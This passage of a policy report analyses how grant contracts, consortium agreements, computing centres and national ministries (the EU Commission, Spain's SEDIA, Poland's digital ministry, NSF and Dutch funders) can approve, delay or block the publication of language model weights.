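There are good reasons for a narrower reading. Annex 2 of the call summarises the same restriction as covering transfers and "exclusive licensing". An exclusive licence gives one party rights that nobody else can have, unlike an open licence. The request for approval also has to describe "the new owner" in detail. A project can do that for a sale, but not for an open release, because it can't know in advance who will download the model. And the Commission is unlikely to have funded an open-source model under a contract that forbids open-source licences.

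The clause's purpose supports the literal reading. An exclusive licence to a foreign company is mainly an economic problem, since Europeans could lose access to technology they paid for. An open licence avoids this problem but makes the weights available to everyone, including hostile governments. The clause applies only when a call restricts participation for reasons of security or strategic autonomy, and there is little security reason to exempt open licences, since they reach the most people.

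The literal reading is somewhat more convincing, at least for the 2023 template. A careful consortium would get written approval before uploading weights under an open licence. OpenEuroLLM may already have that approval. If the Commission signed an Annex 1 that names a worldwide open licence, the partners could argue that its signature was the approval. Their argument would be weaker if Annex 1 made only a vague commitment to openness, because Annex 5 overrides both the main terms of the contract and Annex 1.

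The wording may since have changed. The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), a guide to EU grant contracts, lists an April 2025 correction of a "clerical error" about security obligations for licences. Under the call, the grant agreement was due to be signed in February, so OpenEuroLLM's contract probably predates the correction.

Article 40 of the Horizon Europe regulation allows the Commission to reserve a separate right in a call to object to a transfer of ownership or an exclusive licence. The Commission can use this right if the recipient is in a country outside the programme and the deal is against the EU's interests. The right does not cover non-exclusive open licences. However, Horizon calls that restrict participation for security reasons can also include an approval clause like the one in Digital Europe.

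The two sets of rules can apply to the same model. OpenEuroLLM released its 2-billion-parameter reference models together with HPLT, a project that collects multilingual text and received Horizon Europe funding. If both teams did part of the work under their grants, the weights could count as results of both grants, and the partners would then have to comply with the stricter contract.

### What the Commission can do with the weights itself

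Under the template, a partner that withholds a model from the public might still have to give EU institutions a copy. These institutions can demand free access to results for developing and monitoring policy, as long as the use is non-commercial. In a public emergency, the Commission can also require the partners to license results to third parties on fair and reasonable terms.

The Commission may also be able to publish that copy, though this is less certain. Annex 5 gives it the right to use non-sensitive results for information, communication, dissemination and publicity, including by offering downloadable files and adding results to open-access databases. Read broadly, this would let the Commission upload a model that its makers had decided to withhold.

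The right's stated purposes suggest narrower uses, such as posting a project's brochures and reports. The right also doesn't cover sensitive results, so partners who label the weights as sensitive under Article 13 would have a defence. Partners who withheld the model without giving a reason would have a much weaker one.

### Who would vote if member states held the licence

One possible licensor in the call is a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal entity through which at least three member states run a joint digital project. The Alliance for Language Technologies EDIC (ALT-EDIC) is one such consortium. OpenEuroLLM lists it as a partner, but that does not make it the licensor.

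The EU's 2022 Digital Decade decision, which created this type of consortium, sets out who can vote in each one. An assembly of members makes the main decisions. Member states can vote if they contribute money or other resources; otherwise they can only observe. Companies, universities and other bodies may join if the consortium's statutes allow it, but the member states must together keep a majority of the votes. The statutes also determine how the votes are divided among members.

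The Commission attends ALT-EDIC's assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions on activities that receive money from centrally managed EU programmes, such as Digital Europe. If ALT-EDIC became the licensor for OpenEuroLLM, the Commission could probably block a decision to license the weights. It couldn't use its veto to force a release if the member states refused one.

This arrangement would give governments a direct say over a model that universities and companies built. A majority in the assembly could decide which "European actors" qualify and what conditions they must meet. National security officials, who have no formal role in the project, could influence the decision through their governments' representatives.

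The partners own the results, so the alliance would gain this power only if they gave up their own right to license the model, by transferring ownership, granting an exclusive licence, or promising to release the weights only through the alliance. Otherwise the alliance would be one distributor among several. The call expects the finished model to be available through the AI-on-Demand platform, through the alliance's own EU-funded project, or through another channel, but hosting a model for download does not necessarily include the right to license it.

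### The duty to publish and its exceptions

Article 17 of the template requires partners to promote the project and its results. Annex 5 also requires them to disseminate the results "as soon as feasible, in a publicly available format", subject to restrictions for intellectual property protection, security rules and "legitimate interests".

The duty to disseminate results is a weak basis for demanding weights. Annex 5 defines dissemination as disclosing results to the public by appropriate means, including scientific publications. A team could publish a detailed technical report and argue that it had met this duty. The Commission would then have to rely on the call, which lists weights among the required outputs, and on whatever the team promised in Annex 1.

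The exceptions give partners more room to withhold weights. The template doesn't define "legitimate interests". A company's plan to sell access to the model would probably qualify, since another clause requires partners to protect their results with commercial prospects in mind. The security exception covers security rules, which suggests that it applies to existing obligations and not to any worry a researcher may have. A team that found its model could help someone plan a cyberattack would do better to argue that it has a legitimate interest in not contributing to a crime, or in avoiding liability. This reading is reasonable, but the text doesn't confirm it.

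Horizon Europe puts more emphasis on openness. Its contracts require free online access to scientific publications, and to research data under the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The EIT (2022), the EU's innovation institute, also counts software and algorithms as research outputs in its version of the programme's special rules. Weights could fit that description, but the strict rule on data would cover them only if they were also research data. Like the Digital Europe template, Horizon contracts make exceptions for legitimate interests. They also let one partner object when another plans to publish.

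Article 17 requires partners to tell the Commission in advance about any dissemination they expect to have "a major media impact". The launch of a flagship European model would surely count. Partners only have to inform the Commission, and the article sets no notice period, so an email the evening before would arguably be enough. Even that would give the Commission a chance to object.

The call provides for safety testing but not for what happens after a bad result. One of its performance measures is "validation of the safety of the deployable model, through appropriate testing procedures". The call doesn't specify the tests, set a passing score or name anyone who could stop the release. Evaluators also review the ethics of each proposal, but only before funding.

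If the tests went badly, the partners would have to inform the Commission immediately, because Article 19 requires them to report anything likely to delay the project. They could then ask under Article 39 to amend Annex 1, replacing the open release with controlled access or a later date. The Commission has 45 days to answer after receiving the request or any extra information it asks for, and if it doesn't reply in time, the request counts as rejected. It also can't accept an amendment that would call into question its decision to award the grant, as permanently withholding the weights might if the project's purpose was to publish a model.

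The partners could withhold the weights while they waited for an answer. If the Commission refused, they would have to choose between publishing a model they considered dangerous and risking a breach of contract.

### Penalties

The Commission's fastest response is to suspend the payment deadline. Under Article 29, it can do this at any time if a report is incomplete or if it has doubts about the amount due, and the suspension takes effect on the day it notifies the coordinator. A report that omits a required link to published weights could be grounds for suspension.

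Stronger measures take longer because the Commission must first send a letter with its reasons and allow 30 days for a reply. It can suspend payments or the whole grant if a partner has committed a serious breach or the Commission suspects one. It can terminate the grant, or one partner's participation, if the breach has actually occurred. Some obligations continue after termination, including those on confidentiality, ownership and dissemination.

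The Commission can also reduce the grant, at the final payment or later. The cut must be proportionate to the seriousness and duration of the breach, and the Commission calculates it separately for each partner. If a university was due €1 million and the Commission set a reduction of 20%, the university would lose €200,000. The other partners would keep their money unless they had also breached the contract.

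The Commission will already have paid out much of the money by then. According to the call, it normally pays 80% of the maximum grant near the start, which would be €20 million of a €25 million grant. It can recover money from partners who have broken the rules, but that is harder than refusing a payment.

Penalties work better against partners who withhold weights than against partners who have released them without a required approval, because partners who withhold weights can still publish them.

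Disputes under the contract go to the EU's General Court, where the Commission could also sue a partner for damage caused deliberately or through gross negligence. In serious cases, the Commission can fine an organisation or exclude it from EU funding. A university that depends on European grants for many other projects would probably worry more about exclusion than about losing part of the money for one model.

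## How consortium partners and computing centres can delay or block publication

The consortium agreement in an EU project usually lets each partner object before another publishes, so a single company can delay a model that everyone else wants to release.

Many consortia start from a template called DESCA (Development of Simplified Consortium Agreement). In *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), BayFOR, which advises Bavarian researchers on funding, calls the template the "de facto standard" for EU-funded projects. None of the main changes BayFOR lists for version 2.1, released in March 2026, concerns publication.

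The rules below come from DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), version 2.0 with notes from its drafters. The *Commercial Grade Items Acceptation Methodology Consortium Agreement* (2026), a contract for an unrelated nuclear-safety project, follows a 2025 edition of the model and has the same publication clause, so version 2.1 probably has it too.

We searched for OpenEuroLLM's consortium agreement but did not find it. Its rules may differ from the template's, because Digital Europe funds the project and the template is for Horizon Europe.

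### Notice, objection and delay

Under the template, a partner that wants to publish its own or jointly owned results must notify the other partners at least 45 calendar days in advance. The other partners have 30 calendar days from receiving the notice to object in writing to the coordinator and the partner that plans to publish. If nobody objects in time, the publication can go ahead.

An objection is justified if the publication would do one of the following:

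- adversely affect the protection of the objector's results or background (what it brought into the project, such as data and know-how)
- significantly harm the objector's legitimate interests in relation to its results or background
- include the objector's confidential information

The objector must specify the changes it wants. The partners involved then discuss a solution, and the objector may not "unreasonably continue the opposition" once the others have taken appropriate measures. It can request a delay of up to 90 calendar days from the day it objected. After the delay, the others may publish, "provided that the objections of the objecting Party have been addressed".

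This procedure applies during the project and for one year afterwards. Partners can change the periods, and DESCA suggests they might set different ones for papers, abstracts and books. A consortium could add a separate period for weights, long enough for safety tests, but the template doesn't contain one.

The Horizon Europe grant rules set shorter default periods. According to *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility (Article 17)* (2022), partners get 15 days' notice and 15 days to object unless they agree otherwise. The rules have no 90-day limit. If an objection is justified, the results must stay unpublished until the partners take appropriate steps to protect the objector's interests.

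### Whether an upload is a publication or a licence

Weights also count as results in consortium agreements, but special clauses on software probably don't apply to them. HARMONY's *Consortium Agreement* (2026), which covers a marine pollution project, defines software as sequences of instructions, whereas a weights file contains numbers that a program reads.

An open release fits the template's publication procedure, which covers every form of dissemination, not just papers and presentations. Because the release comes with a licence, it also counts as licensing results, so a careful consortium would follow the rules for both publication and licensing.

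The licensing rules depend on who owns the weights. Under the template, as under the grant agreement, each partner owns the results it generates. Partners own a result jointly if they produced it together and nobody can separate their contributions. Many large models fit this description because one partner's data and another's training code shape the same weights. A partner that only tested the finished model would have a weak claim to own part of it.

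DESCA offers two alternative clauses for joint owners of a result. The stricter one lets each owner use the result freely for non-commercial research and teaching. Before licensing it to outsiders, an owner must give the others 45 days' notice and "fair and reasonable compensation", and the outsiders may not sublicense it.

That clause is a poor fit for an open release. Apache 2.0, for example, expressly allows sublicensing. It is also unclear what compensation would be fair when the licence is free. A company that had hoped to sell the model could ask for a large sum, and the other owners would have no income from the release to cover it.

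The looser clause, which the nuclear-safety contract uses, lets each owner grant non-exclusive licences without asking or paying the others. In a consortium with the same clause, a single co-owner could license the weights to everyone. The other partners would still get 45 days' notice and could object to publication.

### What the partners can decide by vote

The partners' main decision-making body is the general assembly, where each partner has one representative and one vote. It can meet only if two thirds of its members are present or represented, and its decisions need two thirds of the votes cast. If two meetings in a row fall short of this quorum, an extraordinary meeting can decide with fewer members. The assembly can also decide in writing if 51% of all partners agree.

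The template's list of decisions for the assembly doesn't include publishing results. The assembly may take up other matters on its own initiative, but a release can go ahead without a vote if nobody objects to the notice. The assembly must vote on changes to the work plan before they go to the Commission, so a proposal to replace a promised open release with controlled access would need its approval.

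A partner can veto an assembly decision if it can show that the decision would severely affect its work, costs, liabilities, intellectual property or other legitimate interests. It must veto during the meeting if the item was on the original agenda, but has 15 days for late items and written votes. The partners must then make every effort to find a solution, but the voting rules don't specify what happens if they fail.

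A partner can use a veto to try to block either a release or its postponement. For example, if the assembly voted to postpone a release, a university whose researchers needed the published model for their next grant could try to veto that decision.

Some organisations, called associated partners, take part in EU projects without receiving EU money. The nuclear-safety contract bars them from voting on the budget but otherwise gives them the same voting and objection rights as other partners. A foreign company that joined a language model project on these terms could delay the release without having signed the grant agreement.

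The coordinator has much less authority than its title suggests. It passes information between the partners and the Commission, prepares and chairs meetings, submits reports and monitors whether partners keep their commitments. It can't make binding declarations for the others unless one of the contracts explicitly allows it, and it may not extend its own role. Under these terms, a coordinator could not approve a release on everyone's behalf or forbid one, but it controls the agenda and may hold the upload account.

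### An example with 20 partners

Suppose 20 partners jointly own a finished model, and one of them, a university, plans to upload the weights. Another partner, a company that supplied technical manuals as training data, fears that users could get the model to reproduce them.

The consortium uses the template's rules for larger projects, which allow the executive board or a third of the assembly's members (seven of 20) to request an extraordinary meeting. In this example, the company objects on the last possible day and the board requests a meeting the next morning.

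| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The university notifies the other 19 partners |
| 30 | The company objects and requests changes |
| 31 | The chair calls an extraordinary assembly with the minimum 15 days' notice |
| 36 | Last day for the chair to send the agenda |
| 45 | The university could have uploaded the weights if nobody had objected |
| 46 | The assembly meets and votes, and the company can use its veto |
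| 56 | Last day for the chair to send draft minutes |
| 71 | The decision becomes binding if nobody has disputed the minutes |
| 120 | The company's 90-day delay ends |

At least 14 of the 20 partners must attend the meeting or send a proxy. If all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes, so seven partners can block it. If only 14 vote, ten votes are enough. A written vote needs 11 of the 20 partners and could be quicker. The coordinator could open it on day 31, close it on day 41 and wait until day 56 for a possible veto.

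The company would probably lose a vote by 19 to 1, but its objection would still stand, because nothing in the publication clause lets the assembly overrule a partner's objection, even if every other partner votes to do so. The vote would mainly put pressure on the company.

If the company's opposition is unreasonable, the assembly can go further and find the company in breach of contract, and the company can't veto that finding. Under the HARMONY agreement, a partner then has 30 days to remedy the breach. If the breach is substantial and continues, the assembly can declare the partner in default, and the partner then loses its vote and possibly its place in the project.

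If the partners settle the objection, the company can delay the release by at most 75 days, from day 45 to day 120. If it had objected on day 1, the delay would have ended on day 91.

### Whether a delay can become permanent

The publication clause works well for a scientific paper, where the authors can delete a paragraph that reveals a trade secret, but nobody can simply delete the company's manuals from a weights file. The partners could retrain the model without them, though that might cost more than the project's remaining budget. They could also train it further to make it less likely to reproduce the manuals, or give the weights only to applicants who accept conditions, but the company might consider neither measure sufficient.

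Much then depends on when an objection counts as "addressed". The company could argue that the partners have to solve the problem, however long it takes. The grant rules support this reading because they protect the objector's interests without a time limit. The grant agreement also takes precedence if it conflicts with the consortium agreement, as the nuclear-safety contract expressly provides.

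The other partners could reply that appropriate measures are enough, even if the company still objects. Otherwise, a stubborn partner could make the 90-day limit meaningless. I find this reading more convincing for ordinary commercial objections, since the clause forbids unreasonable opposition once such measures have been taken.

A partner has a stronger case for withholding weights permanently if they would reveal its confidential information. Under the template, until five years after the Commission's final payment, partners may not disclose information that another partner marked as confidential. The 90-day limit doesn't end this duty. If the company marked its manuals as confidential and tests show that the model recites them, the company could probably keep the weights private for years. Its case is much weaker if tests find no recitation.

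A company that owns the whole model is in the strongest position to block publication. The template forbids partners from publishing each other's unpublished results or background without the owner's written approval. This rule has no time limit, and the owner doesn't need to give a reason. A company that trained the model alone could therefore indefinitely stop its partners from publishing the weights, although this might breach the grant agreement.

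Partners who can't settle a dispute must follow the procedure in their contract. Under the nuclear-safety agreement, they go to mediation in Brussels and then, if they haven't settled within 60 days, to arbitration. If mediation started on day 120, arbitration would normally begin no earlier than day 180.

The university could still upload the weights in the meantime if it had the file and the account, but that would be risky. The template limits the damages partners owe each other, except for damage a partner causes wilfully, and uploading the file despite a known objection could well count as wilful.

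### Whether misuse is a permitted reason

Suppose the company objects to the release because it fears that someone will use the model to write malware. The publication clause doesn't list misuse as a ground for objecting, so the company would have to argue that the release would significantly harm its legitimate interests.

Those interests must relate to the company's own results or background, so harm to a hospital from a cyberattack would not qualify by itself. The company could argue that it co-owns the model and that serious misuse would damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits. This argument is plausible, particularly if tests had found a specific danger, but a partner that owned no part of the weights would struggle to make it.

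The veto has broader grounds, since it covers a partner's liabilities and other legitimate interests whether or not they relate to its results. However, a partner can only veto a decision of the assembly, so a partner worried about misuse would do well to ask the assembly to vote on the release.

The partner would also need to object early. Testers may discover a dangerous capability on day 35, after the deadline for objections has passed, and the template has no procedure for reopening objections when new evidence appears. The partner could call for an assembly meeting or warn the Commission, but under the publication clause the other partners could still upload the weights on day 45.

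### BLOOM's release without a consortium agreement

BigScience, the research workshop that created the language model BLOOM, had no such contract. More than a thousand researchers from many countries took part in 2021 and 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and French public bodies supplied the computing time. The workshop called itself an open collaboration and was not a legal entity. It published an ethical charter, but no known agreement gave participants a notice period, a vote on the release or a veto.

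BigScience published BLOOM's weights in July 2022 under its Responsible AI License, which lets anyone download and adapt the model but prohibits certain uses. Participants working on law and ethics drafted the licence. According to BigScience's paper on BLOOM, it contains 13 restrictions based on the model's documented limitations and the project's charter, including a ban on using the model to give medical advice. The paper describes the licence as a balance between unrestricted access and responsible use.

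The licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, without listing them. A participant who opposed the release could have tried to argue that nobody had permission to license the model on their behalf. It is unclear whether anyone holds copyright in weights, which would have complicated the argument, and there would have been no deadline or procedure for resolving the dispute.

In practice, Hugging Face was best placed to stop the release because it employed many of the core engineers and ran the site where BigScience published the weights. Its managers could have told staff not to upload them, although other participants with access to the weights might have published them elsewhere. There is no public sign that the company considered blocking the release.

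The lack of a contract made BLOOM easier to publish, because no single institution could invoke a 90-day delay. It also meant that anyone with a serious safety concern had to persuade the people who had the weights.

### What computing centres can require

The team trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. GENCI, the French agency for national computing resources, owns the machine, and IDRIS, a centre of the research organisation CNRS, operates it. GENCI generally gives researchers free computing time for open research, on condition that they publish their results. A scientific paper would normally meet this condition, so the condition is a weak basis for demanding the weights.

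EuroHPC, the EU body behind shared supercomputers such as LUMI, offers free computing time for research. Its calls generally require users to submit a final report and credit EuroHPC in their publications, but neither requirement obliges them to release a model.

The general terms of GENCI and EuroHPC do not appear to give either body a right to approve or forbid a publication, but the agreement for a particular model could contain additional conditions.

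A computing centre has more power over publication while the model is still being trained. If users break its rules, it can suspend their accounts or stop their jobs, and an unfinished model may be of little use. The centre's power falls sharply once the team has copied the finished weights, which can fit on an ordinary portable drive. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters, for example, take up about 352 gigabytes at two bytes each.

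A centre can have a larger say if it joins the consortium. According to Charles University, EuroHPC centres have done this in OpenEuroLLM. If that project follows the DESCA template, each of those centres has a vote in the assembly and gets notice of planned publications. To object, a centre would have to show harm to its own results, background or confidential information, and supplying the processors would not be sufficient grounds.

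## What national ministries and research agencies can do through contracts and budgets

A ministry can pay for a language model by giving a grant, buying a product or telling a public body to build one. Under the US Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency uses a procurement contract to acquire something for its own use and a grant to support work that serves the public. If it expects to be closely involved in that work, it uses a cooperative agreement, which otherwise resembles a grant.

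A ministry that funds a model through a grant usually leaves the weights with the people who trained them. It can attach conditions and hold back money, but it has no general right to decide who gets the weights. A ministry that buys a model can have much more control, because the purchase contract can transfer all rights in the model. If a university built the model, it then needs the ministry's consent to publish the weights. A ministry that instructs a public body may not need ownership, since the body's managers answer to it. Norway's culture ministry gave the National Library such an instruction before the Mímir project.

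A contract's title doesn't reliably show which of these applies. Spain's agreement for its national models is officially a scientific collaboration, but it gives the ministry a buyer's control over the licence.

### Spain: the ministry chooses the licence

ALIA is Spain's public family of language and speech models for Spanish and the country's other official languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinates the work. The digital ministry funds it through its State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), which approved €8.4 million for BSC in August 2024.

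Spanish law requires public bodies to publish such agreements in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE). BOE's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025* (2025) contains the contract that BSC signed on 2 June 2025 with the universities of the Basque Country, Santiago de Compostela, Alicante and Jaén. Each university was to receive about €1.4 million.

Under clause 12, each partner owns what it develops. The partners assign the exploitation rights to SEDIA exclusively, worldwide and with no time limit, and SEDIA chooses the licence for the results. The partners keep a permanent licence for academic work and non-commercial research.

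A university that trains a Galician speech model under this contract therefore owns the model but can't license it to the public. SEDIA could choose a permissive licence, a non-commercial one or no public licence. The clause sets no criteria or deadline, so SEDIA could keep the weights private by not deciding.

SEDIA did not sign the contract. Its rights presumably also rest on its funding resolution of 19 August 2024, because the partners promise to comply with that resolution. A search did not turn up the resolution's text, which may contain further conditions on publication.

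Clause 12 probably doesn't cover ALIA-40B, the best-known ALIA model. The clause applies only to results the partners generate under the agreement, and Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) presented the model in January 2025 (*ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*, 2025), more than four months before they signed. BSC released it under Apache 2.0, and SEDIA can't take the licence back from people who already have a copy. The contract covers later and mostly smaller models, such as speech synthesisers, text classifiers, and small generative models that the universities adapt to a language or to a field such as law.

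Results "affected by" open-source licences are also an exception, and follow the rules of those licences instead. A university that built a small model from ALIA-40B could argue that Apache 2.0 affects the result, so the assignment to SEDIA never took effect and the university can publish. SEDIA could reply that Apache 2.0 lets people put their own terms on modified versions, so nothing in it conflicts with the assignment. SEDIA's reading fits the rest of the clause better, because the partners also promise, expressly to protect the assignment, to avoid licences that would force them to share their work on the same terms.

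### Papers and weights under the Spanish contract

The partners adopted the DESCA template's rules on notice, objection and delay, but changed one phrase. DESCA allows publication after the delay provided the objections "have been addressed", whereas the Spanish text only requires the partners to have taken them into account. The Spanish wording would make it harder for an objector to turn a 90-day delay into a permanent one.

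SEDIA is not a partner, so it has no right to object under this procedure, but it can still block an open release of weights because only SEDIA can grant the licence this requires. A university that gets no objections may publish a paper about its model without that licence. It is less clear whether the academic licence would let the university send the weights to researchers elsewhere, because the clause doesn't mention sublicensing.

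Clause 1 of the ALIA partners' collaboration agreement states that it is not a public procurement contract, since nobody is providing a service for a price. Clause 12 still draws on Article 308 of the procurement law so that other public bodies may use the results. Under that article, an administration that commissions a product normally acquires the intellectual property in it unless the tender documents provide otherwise. The collaboration agreement has much the same outcome.

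The ministry also has authority over BSC. Under the contract, BSC is the ministry's "instrumental entity" and coordinates the project under the ministry's responsibility and direction. The contract would therefore give the ministry some basis for instructing BSC to withhold a model. The universities are independent of the ministry, but within the project they depend on BSC.

A monitoring committee with one representative from each partner meets at least every three months. BSC chairs it and can decide matters after hearing the universities' views, even if four universities object. If BSC thinks a university isn't doing its assigned work, it can warn the university, end its participation and reclaim the money.

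### What the minister promised

A broader agreement, which the ministry itself signed, is more favourable to open release. BOE's *Resolución de 10 de junio de 2025* (2025) contains the agreement, dated 9 April 2025, between 15 bodies, including two ministries, BSC, the same four universities and the language academies. The agreement transfers no money, but it gives BSC the task of coordinating a family of foundation models "published with the most permissive licences possible", while respecting rights in the training data.

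SEDIA would have trouble reconciling a refusal to release a model with that commitment. However, the word "possible" is open to interpretation, and the agreement doesn't list the reasons that could make a permissive licence impossible. Copyright in the training text would clearly count. Fear of misuse might also count, but the agreement doesn't mention it.

Disputes over the wording go to another monitoring committee, which the digital minister chairs. It decides by majority, and the minister breaks ties. If each of the 15 signatories has one vote, a majority is eight. The two ministries, the national AI supervisor, the Cervantes Institute (which promotes Spanish abroad) and BSC could supply five, so the minister would still need three more from universities, academies or a regional foundation.

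The committee can interpret the agreement and check that the signatories comply with it, but can't amend it. Any two members can call a meeting. A university that wanted its model published could use a meeting to press the ministry in front of 13 other institutions, then go to the administrative courts if the committee failed to settle the matter.

The agreement also describes the AI supervisor, AESIA, as the guarantor of the models' openness. But AESIA's president also heads SEDIA, the office that chooses the licence, so AESIA is not a useful check on SEDIA.

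The Royal Spanish Academy checks whether the models follow standard Spanish, and the other academies do the same for their languages. Nothing in the text lets an academy stop a release if a model fails its review.

### How the Spanish funder changed the terms

On 9 March 2026, while the ALIA partners were still working, SEDIA amended its funding resolution to match changes in Spain's EU-funded recovery plan. The partners then had to amend their own contract, which was due to expire at the end of that month. They signed the amendment on 25 March, according to BOE's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026).

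The amendment gave the partners until 30 June 2026 to finish. It also removed €720,000 of indirect costs from the budget, because SEDIA had said it would not accept them. The partners moved the money to staff and subcontracting, and the total stayed at about €7.7 million. The amendment did not change Clause 12.

A funder that can change deadlines and eligible costs in the last month of a contract has considerable influence, even though every partner must agree to an amendment. If a university had refused to sign the amendment in March 2026, the contract would have lapsed with its final models still due.

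The financial penalties in the ALIA contract put more pressure on partners to finish models than to publish them. SEDIA can demand all the money back from BSC if the project misses the milestones in the recovery plan, and the relevant milestone is completion of the work. The amended list of deliverables requires the partners to publish their data-access scripts on GitHub, but gives only delivery dates for language and speech models. A team that found a serious problem in June 2026 could probably have delivered its model to BSC on time without publishing it.

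### Poland: a grant whose owner may be the ministry

The terms of the Polish arrangement are harder to establish because a search did not find the subsidy agreement. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of 18 Polish models that six research institutions built with money from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Wrocław University of Science and Technology led the consortium. Slides on the government's website, gov.pl, put the grant at about 14.5 million złoty for work between 22 January and 31 December 2024.

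Research in Poland (2025), in a report by the Polish Press Agency, states that the ministry "owns the results and oversees its development". Under an ordinary grant, the universities and institutes would probably own the models. If the report is right, the ministry could have refused to publish the models, or published them over the researchers' objections. But the report doesn't quote a contract, and "results" might mean something narrower in the agreement than in a news story.

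The ministry appears to have practical control as well. The models are on Hugging Face under the account CYFRAGOVPL, which closely matches the ministry's domain, cyfra.gov.pl. This suggests that the ministry owns the account, though someone at a research institute may run it day to day.

The ministry also tested the models before their release. Standerski (2025), a deputy digital minister, wrote in reply to a parliamentary question that it did so in the last quarter of 2024, while the consortium was still developing them. The consortium had planned to release the models that December but released them in early 2025. Neither Standerski nor the Polish Press Agency connects the delay with the ministry's tests, and a project that collected its data, trained 18 models and tuned them by hand within a year could easily have run late for other reasons.

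### Who split the Polish licences

The PLLuM models come in open and non-commercial versions, depending on their training data. Agnieszka Karlińska of NASK, a state research institute in the consortium, told the Polish Press Agency that the team first analyzed Polish and EU copyright law, then signed licensing agreements with publishers and checked the terms of publicly available sources. Kocoń and colleagues distinguish works they may use for scientific research from works they may use in an open model.

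The restriction kept most of the Polish text out of the open models. According to CYFRAGOVPL's *PLLuM-12b-nc-base-2507*, the download page for a later non-commercial model, the team collected about 150 billion tokens (words or parts of words) but could use only about 28 billion, less than a fifth, in fully open models.

The choice of licence also depends on the starting model. The consortium built some PLLuM models on Meta's Llama 3.1, so these carry Meta's licence whatever the ministry or the researchers would have preferred. Others have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence or, for the non-commercial versions, a Creative Commons licence.

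The researchers seem to have decided which models would be open and which non-commercial by applying copyright law, publishers' terms and the licences of the models they started from. The ministry may have approved the result, but no public document shows that it made the decision. It could in principle have asked for stricter terms, but opening the non-commercial models would have required new permission from rights-holders.

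The next generation of non-commercial models is harder to get. A Creative Commons non-commercial licence limits how people may use a model but lets anyone have a copy. Applicants for the July 2025 model have to give their name, email address and institution, and only bodies that qualify for a research exception in Polish copyright law can have the weights. These include universities, libraries, museums and institutes of the Polish Academy of Sciences. A startup qualifies only if research is its main activity and it carries out that research independently and continuously.

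This is one of the few cases of controlled access in a state-funded project with published criteria. According to the page, applicants who don't meet the criteria may be refused. NASK handles the applicants' personal data, so it probably reviews the applications. It may share the data with the ministry as the project's funder. The criteria deal only with copyright, so a university department that planned to use the model for propaganda would meet them.

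Few people seem to go through the process. Hugging Face showed four downloads of that model in a month, though approved users need to download it only once.

### The United States: open by promise, with a power to terminate

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, leads OMAI, a project to build fully open models for scientific research. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research, announced $75 million for the project. The chipmaker Nvidia committed another $77 million.

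NSF's standard terms let the recipient, here Ai2, own any copyright in what it makes under the award, and give the government a free, irrevocable and non-exclusive licence. Section 200.315 of the federal grant rules also lets an agency obtain data that a recipient produces under an award, publish it, and authorise others to use it for federal purposes. If weights count as data, NSF could ask Ai2 for weights that Ai2 had decided to withhold, and then publish them. Nobody appears to have tested this with model weights.

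NSF's standard terms require less sharing than OMAI has promised. NSF expects researchers to share their primary data with other researchers within a reasonable time, but it only encourages them to share software. It also allows exceptions, for example to protect people's rights or investigators' legitimate interests. Weights fall somewhere between data and software, so Ai2 could argue that these terms don't oblige it to publish them.

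That argument would not help much in a project whose stated purpose is to produce open models. Under the federal rules, a recipient needs the agency's prior approval to change the scope or objectives of an award. Replacing an open release with controlled access would very likely count as such a change, though a short delay for safety tests probably would not.

NSF has less scope to order Ai2 to keep a model private. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive that NSF's policies still cite, the results of federally funded basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the research, but an NSF official could not rely on that exception merely because they felt uneasy about a model.

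The agency's most drastic option is to terminate the award. Federal rules allow an agency to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", if the award's terms provide for this. NSF used this ground to cancel more than a thousand grants in spring 2025, and recipients challenged many of the cancellations in court. Termination would stop further payments to OMAI but would not give NSF a right to the weights that Ai2 had already trained. Ai2 could still publish them if it could pay its staff to finish the work.

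These are all general terms. NSF usually signs a cooperative agreement for infrastructure projects of this size, which can add project-specific reviews, milestones and approvals. Nvidia's contribution may also come with conditions.

### Dutch grant letters and later changes

The rules on when a funder may change its decision are clearer in the Netherlands. The Dutch state subsidizes many AI projects, including the language model GPT-NL. A subsidy begins with a decision letter, and the General Administrative Law Act governs what the letter may require and how the funder may alter it.

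A subsidy letter can impose obligations that serve the subsidy's purpose. If the ministry is paying for an open model, it can require the recipient to publish the weights, and it can specify the licence or the date. A requirement that doesn't serve that purpose needs a separate legal basis, and even then it may concern only how the recipient carries out the work. For example, a ministry that paid for an open Dutch model could not easily use the letter to require exclusive access for its own officials.

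A subsidy doesn't by itself oblige the recipient to finish the work, but under Article 4:36 the ministry can sign an additional agreement that does. Without one, a university that stops before training is complete, or refuses to publish, risks its subsidy, but the ministry generally can't force it to deliver through the courts.

If the ministry becomes worried about misuse after it has sent the letter, two main provisions let it change the subsidy to the recipient's disadvantage until it sets the final amount.

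Article 4:48 lets the ministry reduce or withdraw the money retroactively when the recipient is at fault, for instance because it has broken a condition or supplied false information. The ministry would have no such grounds against a university that had followed its plan and was about to publish as promised.

Article 4:50 applies when changed circumstances or changed views weigh heavily against continuing the subsidy on the same terms. A new finding that models of this kind help people make weapons might be enough. The ministry must give reasonable notice and compensate the recipient for losses from relying on the original decision. For example, if a university had hired engineers for two years, the ministry might have to pay for the rest of their contracts.

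The recipient can object within six weeks and then go to court. This makes a formal change slow and potentially expensive, which protects a research team from a minister's passing concern. It also gives a worried ministry a reason to ask informally for a delay instead.

None of these provisions gives the ministry the weights. The ministry can stop paying for an open release, but a university that owns the model could still publish the weights and lose the funding. To prevent that, the ministry would need a contractual right over the model or a separate legal power.

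### Renewal of funds

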